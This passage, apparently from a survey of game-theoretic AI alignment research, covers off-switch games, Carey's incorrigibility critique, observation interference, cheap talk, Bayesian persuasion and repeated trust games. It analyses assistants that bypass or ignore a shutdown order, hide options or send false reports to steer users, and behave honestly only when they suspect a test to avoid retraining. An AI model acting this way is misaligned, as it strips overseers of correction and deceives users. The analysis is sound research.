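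The argument assumes that asking is free. If asking lowered the person's payoff by 5 through lost time and irritation, the assistant in the example would do better to send the draft. The game also lasts one round, and the assistant can learn only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that with other sources of information, an assistant might disable the switch, look up what it needs, and then decide for itself. As in every assistance game, the assistant's only goal from the start is to do what is good for her.

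### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether or not the draft should be sent. The expected payoff of waiting for her decision is 0.8 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 20 × p, or 8 − 12p. This exceeds the expected payoff of 4 from sending the draft without asking only if p is below 1/3. If she errs more often than that, an assistant whose only goal is to benefit her will send the draft without asking.

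In this example, blocking good actions reduces the value of deferring to a person twice as much as allowing bad ones at the same rate. If she blocks a good action with probability r and allows a bad one with probability q, waiting yields 8 − 8r − 4q, which beats acting only if 2r + q is below 1. If she approves everything, the assistant is indifferent, since asking her has the same result as not asking. But if she blocks more than half of its good actions, the assistant bypasses her, even if she catches every bad one.

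It is sometimes clearly right for an assistant to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge.

The same reasoning is harder to accept when the person is an adult and the assistant has simply learned a lot about her. If it believes that sending is good with probability 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1p, so it defers only if she errs less than 2% of the time. If it is certain, waiting is optimal only if she never errs.

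Real mistakes are probably less frequent when more is at stake, which the noisily rational model allows for. For an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how strongly her decisions respond to U. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

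Too much uncertainty can make an assistant less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated customers who each gave the assistant a noisy estimate of what an action was worth to them. Average payoffs were highest when the assistant was as uncertain as Bayes' rule warranted. A more uncertain assistant had a stronger incentive to wait but did less good, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

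### A wrong reward model

The incentive to wait also disappears if the assistant gives no probability to the action being bad. Suppose a programmer's sign error turns the −20 in the example into +20. The assistant now expects 12 from acting and 12(1 − p) from waiting. Because it believes sending is always good, it treats any refusal as a mistake. If she errs even one time in a hundred, it sends the draft without asking. She then gets 4 on average, when waiting would have given her 7.88.

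Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), made this objection with a slightly longer game. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is 2 or −50. The person recommends an action and the assistant decides whether to follow the recommendation. One assistant in ten has the sign of θ's effect wrong and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 for either θ, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. A faulty assistant is paired with a person with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average payoff is −1.05.

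Letting her order a shutdown after the risky course has begun doesn't help, because the faulty assistant ignores the order. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the reward are correct.

Carey goes through several repairs:

- Programmers can hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. A person who always recommends the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the assistant disobeys gets 0.9 on average. But if the assistant can reach its goal by a route where she cannot give the order, the faulty version takes that route.
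- They can reward the assistant heavily for shutting down. It then shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and the person gets 0.
- They can pay it as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on, a scheme called utility indifference. In Carey's simplest version this works if avoiding the switch costs the assistant something. It fails if avoidance brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the assistant can use the switch's hardware for something else.
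- They can test the assistant first. Under a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues, it obeys for a fixed number of steps and checks how well its model predicts her recommendations. If the predictions are poor, it defers to her from then on. Carey's counterexample is an assistant that cannot tell two of its actions apart. It predicts her recommendations perfectly, passes the test, and then always carries out the worse of the two.

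One reply is that the assistant was uncertain about the wrong things. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reads Carey as showing that a system may resist correction if its designers misspecify its uncertainty about the reward. In the draft example, the assistant with the sign error could assign some probability to its reward model being wrong and sending being worth −20. If the person errs 1% of the time, the assistant defers to her once that probability exceeds about 0.6%.

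However, this doubt has to cover the error that actually occurred. Carey argues that a system cannot reason over every possible world and every possible set of values, so its builders will rely on approximations, which would also have to be free of mistakes. A shutdown button is meant for cases where other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on all of them having worked. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, attached to an assistant with no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe such a system but does not construct one.

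A correct reward model isn't enough either if the assistant interprets the person too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also prove a general form of the inference ceiling from the block game. If k actions are best for her goal, and the rival goal has m best actions, including all k of these, the ceiling for a prior b is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). If k and m are equal, the assistant learns nothing from her action. Unlike Carey's assistant, this one can represent her true goal, but it won't infer it in time.

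### Where the assistant's belief comes from

In the off-switch game, the assistant has a belief about U, but the game doesn't describe how it formed that belief. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add this step by recasting the game as a signalling game. The person's message is a set of choices between pairs of options, and the assistant fits a statistical model of her utility function to those choices. It can then replace the status quo with a new option at once, do nothing, or defer to her. In their example, an employee of an online shop would refund a customer immediately, and the assistant might suggest asking for the item back first.

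They criticise the earlier analysis by Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, and for giving the assistant nothing to learn from. They instead model a boundedly rational person, who values each option with some random error and so mostly confuses options that are close in value.

They prove that the assistant always stays under her supervision if she is perfectly rational. If she is boundedly rational, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function. An assistant that treats its estimate of her utility as exact expects her decision only to add errors. For example, if it estimates that the new option is better than doing nothing by 1 unit, and her error on each option has a standard deviation of 1, it expects her to choose correctly 76% of the time. Deferring then has an expected yield of 0.76,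 while acting yields 1. If the estimate were −1, deferring would yield less than doing nothing.

Now suppose the assistant attaches a standard deviation to its estimate. If the standard deviation is 2, deferring yields about 1.26 and the assistant defers. If it is 1, deferring yields about 0.91 and the assistant still acts alone. So explicit uncertainty is necessary for the assistant to defer, but not sufficient.

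Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should give up point predictions, such as those of standard neural networks. The reward models used in RLHF make point predictions, because they give each answer a single score. But the theorem covers an assistant that uses its estimate to choose between acting and deferring. Developers could also train a system to ask by rewarding it for asking, which the game-theoretic model doesn't include.

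The basic version also allows little signalling, because each type of person can send only one message. Benavoli and colleagues show that in some variants the person has no incentive to lie, but this is not true of every assistance game. In the paperclips game, a person who slightly preferred staples did better by acting as if she had no preference.

For shutdown itself, they propose ranking a shutdown instruction above every other consideration, so that no gain on the task could outweigh it. An error in the task's reward, like the one in Carey's game, would then not affect whether the assistant obeys, but an assistant that confuses shutting down with some other action would still fail.

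### When the assistant knows more than the person

In the models so far, the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the others, including that the person is perfectly rational and shares a payoff with the assistant.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

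| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. With these choices, the average payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks her only when the code is modern. If she answers as before, the average payoff rises to 7/4, the highest that any pair of strategies can achieve. The assistant now sometimes acts without consulting a rational person whose goals it shares. On version 2.0, running the legacy code loses 1, and she would have stopped it had she known the code was legacy. The assistant accepts this loss because, if it asked, she would also refuse the legacy code on version 1.0, where running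 it is worth 3.

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting becomes optimal if the assistant has no information that the person lacks, or if it can freely send her everything it has observed. In the file example, sending everything raises the average to 2, because she then runs the code in exactly the two cases where it works. The assistant never needs to wait if the person has no information that it lacks, or if she can send it everything she knows.

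Partial versions of these remedies can make the assistant wait for the person's decision less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the optimal assistant always waits when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it waits for her decision on one type of code and runs the other without asking. Her average payoff still rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less often.

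Letting the assistant send more messages also does not reliably make it defer more. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant can observe three different things. If it can send no information, it always waits. If it has two messages, it uses them to separate two rare observations and acts alone on the third, which can be arbitrarily common. If it has three messages, it can go back to always waiting. The average payoff rises from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25, even though the assistant defers less with two messages than with none or three.

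The payoff never falls in these cases because both players adjust perfectly to the new information. But if the person ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to ask, giving her more information can leave her worse off. Garber and colleagues consider such a person realistic because, in experiments, people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps ahead.

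Bypassing the person in these games is good for her by construction. Garber and colleagues think it should still worry designers, because a model's payoff may leave out part of what she wants. It is also a problem in practice, because someone who sees only that an assistant ran code without asking cannot tell whether the assistant had a good private reason or a sign error.

### Withholding information from a person one wants to help

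An assistant can leave the decision to the person and still steer it by controlling what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies when an assistant that shares her goal would do this. It calls an action observation-interfering if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative observation.

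In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant can see which versions will work with her other software. It cannot write to her, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose three are available and one works. With the full list, she picks the working version one time in three. If the assistant hides the two that don't work, she always picks the one that does. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game involves hiding versions, and she doesn't have to know that the assistant is doing so.

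Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair avoids this kind of interference if the assistant has no private information. The same is true if the assistant can send her unlimited free messages, because it can then show the full list and say which version works. They doubt that such communication will always be possible in practice, since messages take time to read and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

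They also prove that interference is never necessary if it is judged by the assistant's whole policy. A user who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy still has calibrated beliefs when it interferes. However, few users know their assistant's policy.

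An assistant may also interfere to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose between a machine of this kind and one with graphics chips, and it doesn't know which she prefers. It can make one of the current options look like a graphics machine and see what she picks. This false report counts as interference even at the level of the whole policy. There is an optimal pair of policies without interference, but it requires her to use her choice between two similar machines as a code for a preference about something else. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't solve the problem, but Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions does, because she can then state her preference.

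The third reason, human error, can apply even when neither player has private information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which is better and by how much, whereas a short summary shows only which is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. She does worse with the manual because she chooses less carefully when she learns that only 1 unit is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. With β = 0.1 the order reverses, to 2.39 for the summary and 2.60 for the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is a game in which the assistant does better by interfering with what the person observes,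 but which information it should withhold depends on details of the error model that nobody has measured for real users.

In a simulation, a person chose among five products. Each product's value was the sum of one attribute that she could see and another that only the assistant might see. When the assistant saw none of the second attributes, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more of them it saw, the more it gained by hiding products, though hiding too many made less use of what she knew. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products and so make the choice for her, even though the assistant knew less about the products than she did.

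## Theory: communication when interests differ

In the games above, where the person and the assistant wanted the same thing, letting the assistant tell her more never lowered the payoff, provided that both adjusted to the new messages. If the assistant wants something slightly different, she has reason to doubt what it tells her, and it may no longer be able to tell her things that both would like her to know. Economists usually study this problem with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect payoffs, do not bind anyone and cannot be checked.

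### How much a biased adviser can say

Suppose a writing assistant has read a long draft and knows what share x of it needs rewriting, where every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A person who has no time to read the draft reads the assistant's message and chooses a share y to rewrite. Her loss is (y − x)², which is smallest when y equals x. The assistant's training favoured heavier editing, and its loss is (y − x − b)², which is smallest when she rewrites b more than the draft needs. She knows the assistant's bias, b.

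If b = 0.1, she can't take the assistant's figures at face value, because it would report 0.6 for a draft that needs 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from every figure doesn't help, because the assistant would then report 0.7 for the same draft. No system of exact reports is stable, because the assistant always gains by claiming a little more.

Vaguer messages can last. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which interval contains x. With these losses, the intervals take a few lines to find. When she learns that x lies between two cut points, she does best to choose the midpoint. At a cut point, the assistant must be indifferent between the messages on either side, because otherwise it would use the better one for drafts just across the line. The share it would like at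 the cut point aᵢ, which is aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

aᵢ + b = ½ · [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

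At b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two messages are possible. The lower interval has length 0.3. The assistant says "light" for drafts below 0.3, and she rewrites 0.15 of the draft; it says "heavy" for drafts above 0.3, and she rewrites 0.65. For a draft at exactly 0.3, the assistant would like her to rewrite 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. "Light" is the more precise message because it goes against the assistant's bias. When b is 1/4 or more, two intervals no longer fit, and she learns nothing from the assistant's messages.

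The table shows her average loss with the best set of messages. The last column shows the most she would lose on average if she let the assistant choose y. The assistant would choose x + b, giving her a loss of b².

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Her loss when she decides on its advice | Her loss when the assistant decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
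| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |

In every row she does better by handing over the decision than by taking advice and deciding herself. This holds only because the bias is small and she knows its size, so it does not justify deferring to an assistant whose aims nobody has measured. The assistant also does worse because she cannot fully trust its reports. At b = 0.1 its average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could report x exactly and she could believe it.

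As in the draft game, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages, and economists call this babbling. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns x, and that the receiver's payoff in it rises as the two players' preferences get closer. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021) replaced it and confirmed the theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

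Garrido-Merchán interprets b as the misalignment between two reward functions. For an assistant, that is the gap between what its training rewarded and what the person wants. On this view, more bandwidth can't help. At b = 0.1, the assistant may write ten pages, but she will still learn only "light" or "heavy" from them. He calls this a hard limit that no architecture can exceed.

The result also depends on how the gap varies across drafts, and the calculation assumes the same b for every draft. If training produced an assistant that always preferred more rewriting, it would send whichever message led to the most rewriting, whatever the draft, and its messages would carry no information. People are also not always as strategic as the theory assumes, and senders in laboratory versions of the game tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

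### Costly signals, evidence and commitment

A message can be more believable if sending it reduces the sender's payoff. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can show employers that an applicant is able, even if his studies taught him nothing, because able people need less effort to earn one. Suppose, similarly, that an assistant gains 1 whenever the person accepts its advice, and that it can attach a working demonstration. Providing the demonstration reduces its payoff by 0.4 if the advice is sound and by 1.3 if it isn't. If she accepts only advice that comes with a demonstration, an assistant with sound advice gains 0.6 by providing one, and an assistant with unsound advice would lose 0.3. If both reductions were below 1, the assistant would provide a demonstration whether or not its advice was sound, and she would learn nothing from it.

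Garrido-Merchán suggests that a small penalty on messages, such as a limited bandwidth budget, could help players avoid babbling. But in Spence's model, the signal has to be harder for some senders to produce than for others. A language model can argue for a false conclusion at length and with confidence about as easily as for a true one, so length and polish, which show some effort in a human adviser, are poor signals of whether the model's conclusion is true. A program that the recipient can run is a better signal.

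Evidence can also make communication credible when interests differ. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), Navin Kartik divides most earlier theory into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, and studies a case between the two. In disclosure models, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, the sender can withhold information but can't lie.

This restriction makes communication possible even with the assistant that always wants more rewriting. Suppose it can either prove x to her or stay silent. If she responded to silence by rewriting half the draft, the assistant would prove any x above 0.5. Silence would then indicate an x below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so she would rewrite only a quarter of the draft, and the assistant would also prove any x above 0.25. Repeating the argument lowers her response to silence to 0, so she learns x whatever its value.

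The argument fails if the assistant might have nothing to show. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that it has no proof. Her best response to silence, s, is then an average over assistants without proof and assistants that are hiding a figure below s:

s = (½ · ½ + ½ · s · s/2) / (½ + ½ · s)

The solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so the assistant hides every figure below that. She also has to be able to check what it shows her. She can look up a sentence it quotes from the draft, but can't easily check a claim that it found no other problems.

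*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead lets the sender commit to a way of producing information before anyone knows the truth. In its main example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction chooses which investigation to run and must by law report the full outcome to the judge. The example's numbers also fit an assistant that wants a person to approve plans, 30% of which are good. The person gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so she approves a plan if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. Without any information she rejects every plan, and with a perfect test she approves 30% of them.

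The assistant does better with a lenient test, which passes every good plan and 3/7 of the bad ones. The share of plans that pass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of these are good, which is just enough for her to approve them all. The assistant gets approval 60% of the time without saying anything false, even though she knows how the test works and why the assistant chose it.

No test can get more than 0.6 of the plans approved. By Bayes' rule, her probability after the test must average 0.3, the same as before it. She approves a plan only when her probability is at least 0.5, so she can approve at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem by graphing the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. The curve's height at the prior is the most the sender can get. Here the payoff is 0 for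 beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

The person gains nothing from the test. She approves the 30% of plans that are good and rejects the 40% that fail, so she decides correctly 70% of the time. She would also be right 70% of the time if she rejected every plan without reading it.

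She could protect herself by being harder to convince, if the assistant knew she would stick to it. If she approved only at 0.9, the assistant's best test would pass one bad plan in 21, and she would decide correctly 97% of the time. If she approved at 0.4, her wishes would be closer to the assistant's, but its best test would pass nine bad plans in 14. Making the two sides' preferences more similar can thus reduce how much the sender reveals, a result that Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast with earlier work on strategic communication.

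This result requires the assistant to commit to a reporting rule before it sees the plan. If it could choose its words afterward, it would report a pass every time and she would approve nothing. In the rewriting game, the ability to commit would help both players, because the assistant would choose to report x exactly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for the sender when its payoff is a convex function of the receiver's beliefs, as it is in that game. Whether commitment serves the person therefore depends on the assistant's preferences.

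A developer that fixes an AI model's weights and publishes how it behaves comes close to making such a commitment. The game-theoretic model also requires the receiver to know the AI's policy, which few users do. Both sides must agree on a list of possible states of the world. One participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion about persuasive AI, expects such a list to be practically impossible in most cases.

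In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose reversing the roles by having people design the information an AI system receives, so that the action the system prefers is also the one people want. People would then have to control what the system can find out, which is difficult if it searches for information itself.

### A sender that learns from reward

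Economists normally assume that a sender works out its best message by reasoning. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces this sender with a simple reinforcement-learning program. The state x takes one of K evenly spaced values, all equally likely, and there are K messages. The program keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each message in each state. After every round, it moves the entry it has just used towards the payoff it received. It chooses messages by the same formula as the noisily rational person, but occasionally sends one at random. The receiver knows the program's current policy and chooses her best response to it. She doesn't try to teach the program, because she is one of many users.

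When the sender and receiver want the same thing (b = 0), the program moves from babbling to informative messages as it learns. If one message happens to be sent slightly more often in some state, the receiver's response to it shifts slightly towards that state. This raises the payoff from sending the message in that state and lowers it in distant states, so the tendency reinforces itself.

Calvano and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the receiver does. They score a language at 0 if she does no better than without advice and at 1 if she does as well as with full information. If learning settles, the score is at least 1 minus a quantity that shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The proof shows that in any stable language, each message covers a group of neighbouring states, the middle state has a message to itself, and adjacent groups differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the worst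 such language has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle and scores 0.98. The lowest score among 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling was also 0.98.

However, no run ended with full revelation, even when the program started there. Because the program sometimes sends messages at random, a report of 0.1 occasionally comes from another state, so the receiver responds with a figure a little closer to the middle. The program then learns to compensate by exaggerating, and the messages near both ends of the scale merge. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always prevented this. The theorem also assumes that all states are equally likely, so it does not cover the unequal odds that left some of Skyrms's populations without meaningful signals.

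If interests differ by more than half the distance between neighbouring states (b > 0.025 with 21 states), the theorem implies that learning doesn't settle at any equilibrium of the cheap-talk game. Calvano and colleagues had already shown that it can settle only near an equilibrium, so the language never stops changing. In simulations with b at 0.1 and 0.2, the sender ended up using shared messages for the highest states. For each lower state, the sender kept switching to a message used for a higher one. The lowest state's old message fell out of use, so the receiver treated it as noise and responded with a figure near 0.5. The sender then began using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continued.

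Although no single protocol lasted in these simulations, information kept getting through, and both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the static game. This counts against Garrido-Merchán's hard limit and his claim that training cannot sustain an informative protocol unless it is an equilibrium.

Information gets through because the receiver always knows the current language. Calvano and colleagues expect that if the receiver adapted more slowly than the program, the program would over-correct against outdated responses, and communication could collapse into babbling. Someone whose assistant changes with each update, without notice of what changed, is closer to that case than to the simulated one. Developers who don't know whether there is a bias also have no safe training schedule. Reducing the randomness slowly produces full revelation when interests match, but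 in the simulations with a bias it eventually lowered the sender's payoff.

### What changes when the sender is an AI system

If developers train away part of the bias, the interval result still holds for the remaining bias, b, and implies that precision improves slowly as b falls. The largest number of messages is roughly 1/√(2b), so doubling it requires cutting b to a quarter of its value.

The difficulty is more serious if the assistant takes this retraining into account. With a bias of 0.1, it might report x exactly whenever it suspects a test, to avoid being changed. The derivation of the cut points relied on the assistant's indifference between two of her responses, so it no longer applies. Accurate reports during testing also do not show that b is 0. A repeated-game model is needed to study how far concern for its record would keep such an assistant honest over many rounds.

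The person may also not know the bias, and how much she loses by misjudging it varies greatly. Suppose she believes the assistant is unbiased when b is 0.1. It overstates every figure by 0.1, and she follows it. Her average loss is then at most 0.01, less than the 0.031 she would lose in the best equilibrium if she knew the bias. But in the game about plans, an assistant that wants approval and has made no commitment calls every plan good. She is right 30% of the time if she believes it and 70% if she ignores it. So she can't use the results for a known bias to decide how much to trust an assistant whose aims are hidden from her.

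Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model one-off advice from an AI consultant whose preferences may differ from the user's and are not directly under her control. The user and the consultant exchange messages, which form a transcript τ, and then the user chooses an action a. With ω for the state of the world, their payoffs are:

- user: u(a, ω) − c(τ), where c is the cost of the conversation
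- consultant: v(τ, ω)

The consultant's payoff doesn't depend on what the client does or how it turns out for her. Immorlica and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that a deployed system usually has access only to the conversation. In cheap talk, by contrast, the sender cares about the receiver's action and not about the message itself.

In Immorlica and colleagues' main example, training rewards the consultant for advice that seems helpful when the user reads it, which may favour striking facts over representative ones. They construct a case in which a rational user gains nothing from such a consultant, although everything it tells her is accurate. This can happen, for example, if every plan, good or bad, has some unexpectedly attractive feature. The consultant can truthfully describe that feature each time, and the user will learn nothing about which plans are good. Banning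 false statements doesn't solve this problem, but Immorlica and colleagues suggest that asking users to judge the advice after acting on it might.

The user can also have reasons to mislead the consultant. In another of their examples, she tells it what she values, and it searches a set of options that only it knows. It picks the option with the highest stated value minus a penalty that its designer has attached to some outcomes. If she knows the penalty, she can cancel it by overstating what she wants. But this can backfire when she doesn't know the options. A user who wants detail, for instance, might ask for the longest possible answer because she knows the designer penalises length. If the consultant has little information to give, it will pad the answer.

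In Crawford and Sobel's model, any word could stand for any interval, but an AI system inherits its language from people. Calvano and colleagues also ran simulations in which departing from the natural wording carried a small penalty, or in which some receivers took every message literally. The program then learned to use the natural wording, but the patterns of learning were otherwise unchanged. A shared language therefore helps settle which words the players use, but it doesn't remove the conflict over what the assistant should report.

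Literal meaning makes it possible to penalise lies, which can change the interval result. Suppose that reporting r when the truth is x adds k(r − x)² to the assistant's loss. On a scale without an upper end, there is an equilibrium in which the assistant always overstates by b/k, and the person subtracts b/k and recovers x exactly. The assistant doesn't exaggerate further because the extra penalty would cancel what it gained from her response. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, it overstates by 0.1. So even a modest penalty can replace two vague messages with exact, though inflated, reports. On a scale that ends at 1, there isn't room to overstate the highest values by the full b/k, so reports near the top merge. The person also has to know b and k. If she takes the reports literally instead, the assistant overstates by b/(1 + k), and she rewrites 0.05 more than the draft needs.

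### When each user leaves the checking to others

Disclosure and penalties for lying both depend on somebody checking what the assistant reports. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, examines why users might stop checking. Hila models whether the AI system will produce a false answer as part of the state of the world, which the user cannot control, rather than treating the system as a player with beliefs and aims. The user tries a way of working with the system, keeps it while enough of the results are satisfactory, and changes it after too many errors.

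A habit that suits each user can be bad for all of them. Suppose two colleagues each use an assistant to write a document that both rely on. Checking a document takes time that its author values at 3, and the check is worth 2 to each colleague. If both check, each gets 4 − 3 = 1, and if neither checks, each gets 0. If only one checks, she gets −1 and her colleague gets 2. Each therefore does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Hila argues that delegation to AI systems can produce one across a society, with a gradual decline in shared standards of evidence. Hila calls the result sociotechnical lock-in, after the economist Brian Arthur's work on how an inferior technology can persist once most people have adopted it.

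Hila compares users who act without communicating, users who take cues from those around them, and users under institutional norms. Better communication and norms can prevent the bad outcome by committing people to check, for example through a workplace rule that authors must verify every citation. The argument is theoretical, and it applies more strongly when more of the benefit of checking goes to other people, because someone who is the only person harmed by a wrong answer already has good reason to check it.

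Treating the AI system as part of the environment probably understates the problem. If the assistant adapts its reports to its users, less checking also weakens its incentive to be accurate. Correcting the assistant involves a similar dilemma. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient user could teach their program to report as she prefers by responding badly to messages she doesn't want, at least if the program gives weight to future payoffs. She would make worse decisions in the meantime, but everyone else who uses the program would share the benefit.

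## Theory: repeated interaction

A person who will need the assistant again can choose its next task based on how it handled the last one. Economists study this with repeated games, in which players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

### The threat to stop delegating

Suppose a person can delegate a task to an assistant or leave it undone. If she delegates and the assistant is diligent, each player gets 2. If it is careless, it gets 3 and she gets −1. If she doesn't delegate, both get 0. When they meet only once, the assistant does better by being careless. She foresees this and doesn't delegate, so both get 0 when they could have had 2 each.

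Now let them repeat the game without a fixed end, with a discount factor δ. She delegates until the assistant is careless once, and never again after that. A diligent assistant gets

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

A careless AI system gets 3 once and then nothing. Diligence is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. The person's threat to refuse is credible because once she expects carelessness, she loses nothing by refusing. James Friedman used the same kind of threat, a permanent return to the one-round equilibrium, in a theorem that *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates and extends.

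The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of language models in social dilemmas, tells the models that this chance is 80%. At δ = 0.8, always being diligent is worth 10 to the assistant, while being careless is worth 3.

The threshold rises with the payoff from carelessness. If that payoff is g instead of 3, diligence requires δ ≥ 1 − 2/g, which is 0.9 when g is 20 and 0.99 when g is 200. Repetition therefore gives little protection against a single betrayal with a very large payoff.

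### Too many equilibria

Permanent diligence is only one possible outcome. Suppose the assistant is careless on every second task, and the person accepts this because it would be careless on every task if she ever refused. She averages 0.5 and the assistant averages 2.5. On a careless turn she gives up 1 now for 2 in the next round, so she accepts if δ is at least 1/2. The assistant has no reason to change either, so this is also an equilibrium.

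Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player version of the folk theorem covers every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach together and that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to. For each such pair, if both players are patient enough, some equilibrium produces those payoffs using only threats that the players would carry out. In the trust game, each player can hold the other to 0, so the person's average payoff can be anything above 0 and up to 2, and the assistant's can come close to 8/3.

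Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The theorem can show that a diligent assistant is possible, but it is much less useful for predicting what an assistant will do, because doing every task well and skimping on half of them are both consistent with it.

Most assistants serve many people, each of whom may use them only once. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, show that a long-run player can still have reason to cooperate with a series of one-time players if they know what happened before. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives if the one-time player moves first, but not if she moves second or at the same time. In the trust game, the user moves first and has no incentive to defect, so the threshold of 1/3 still applies.

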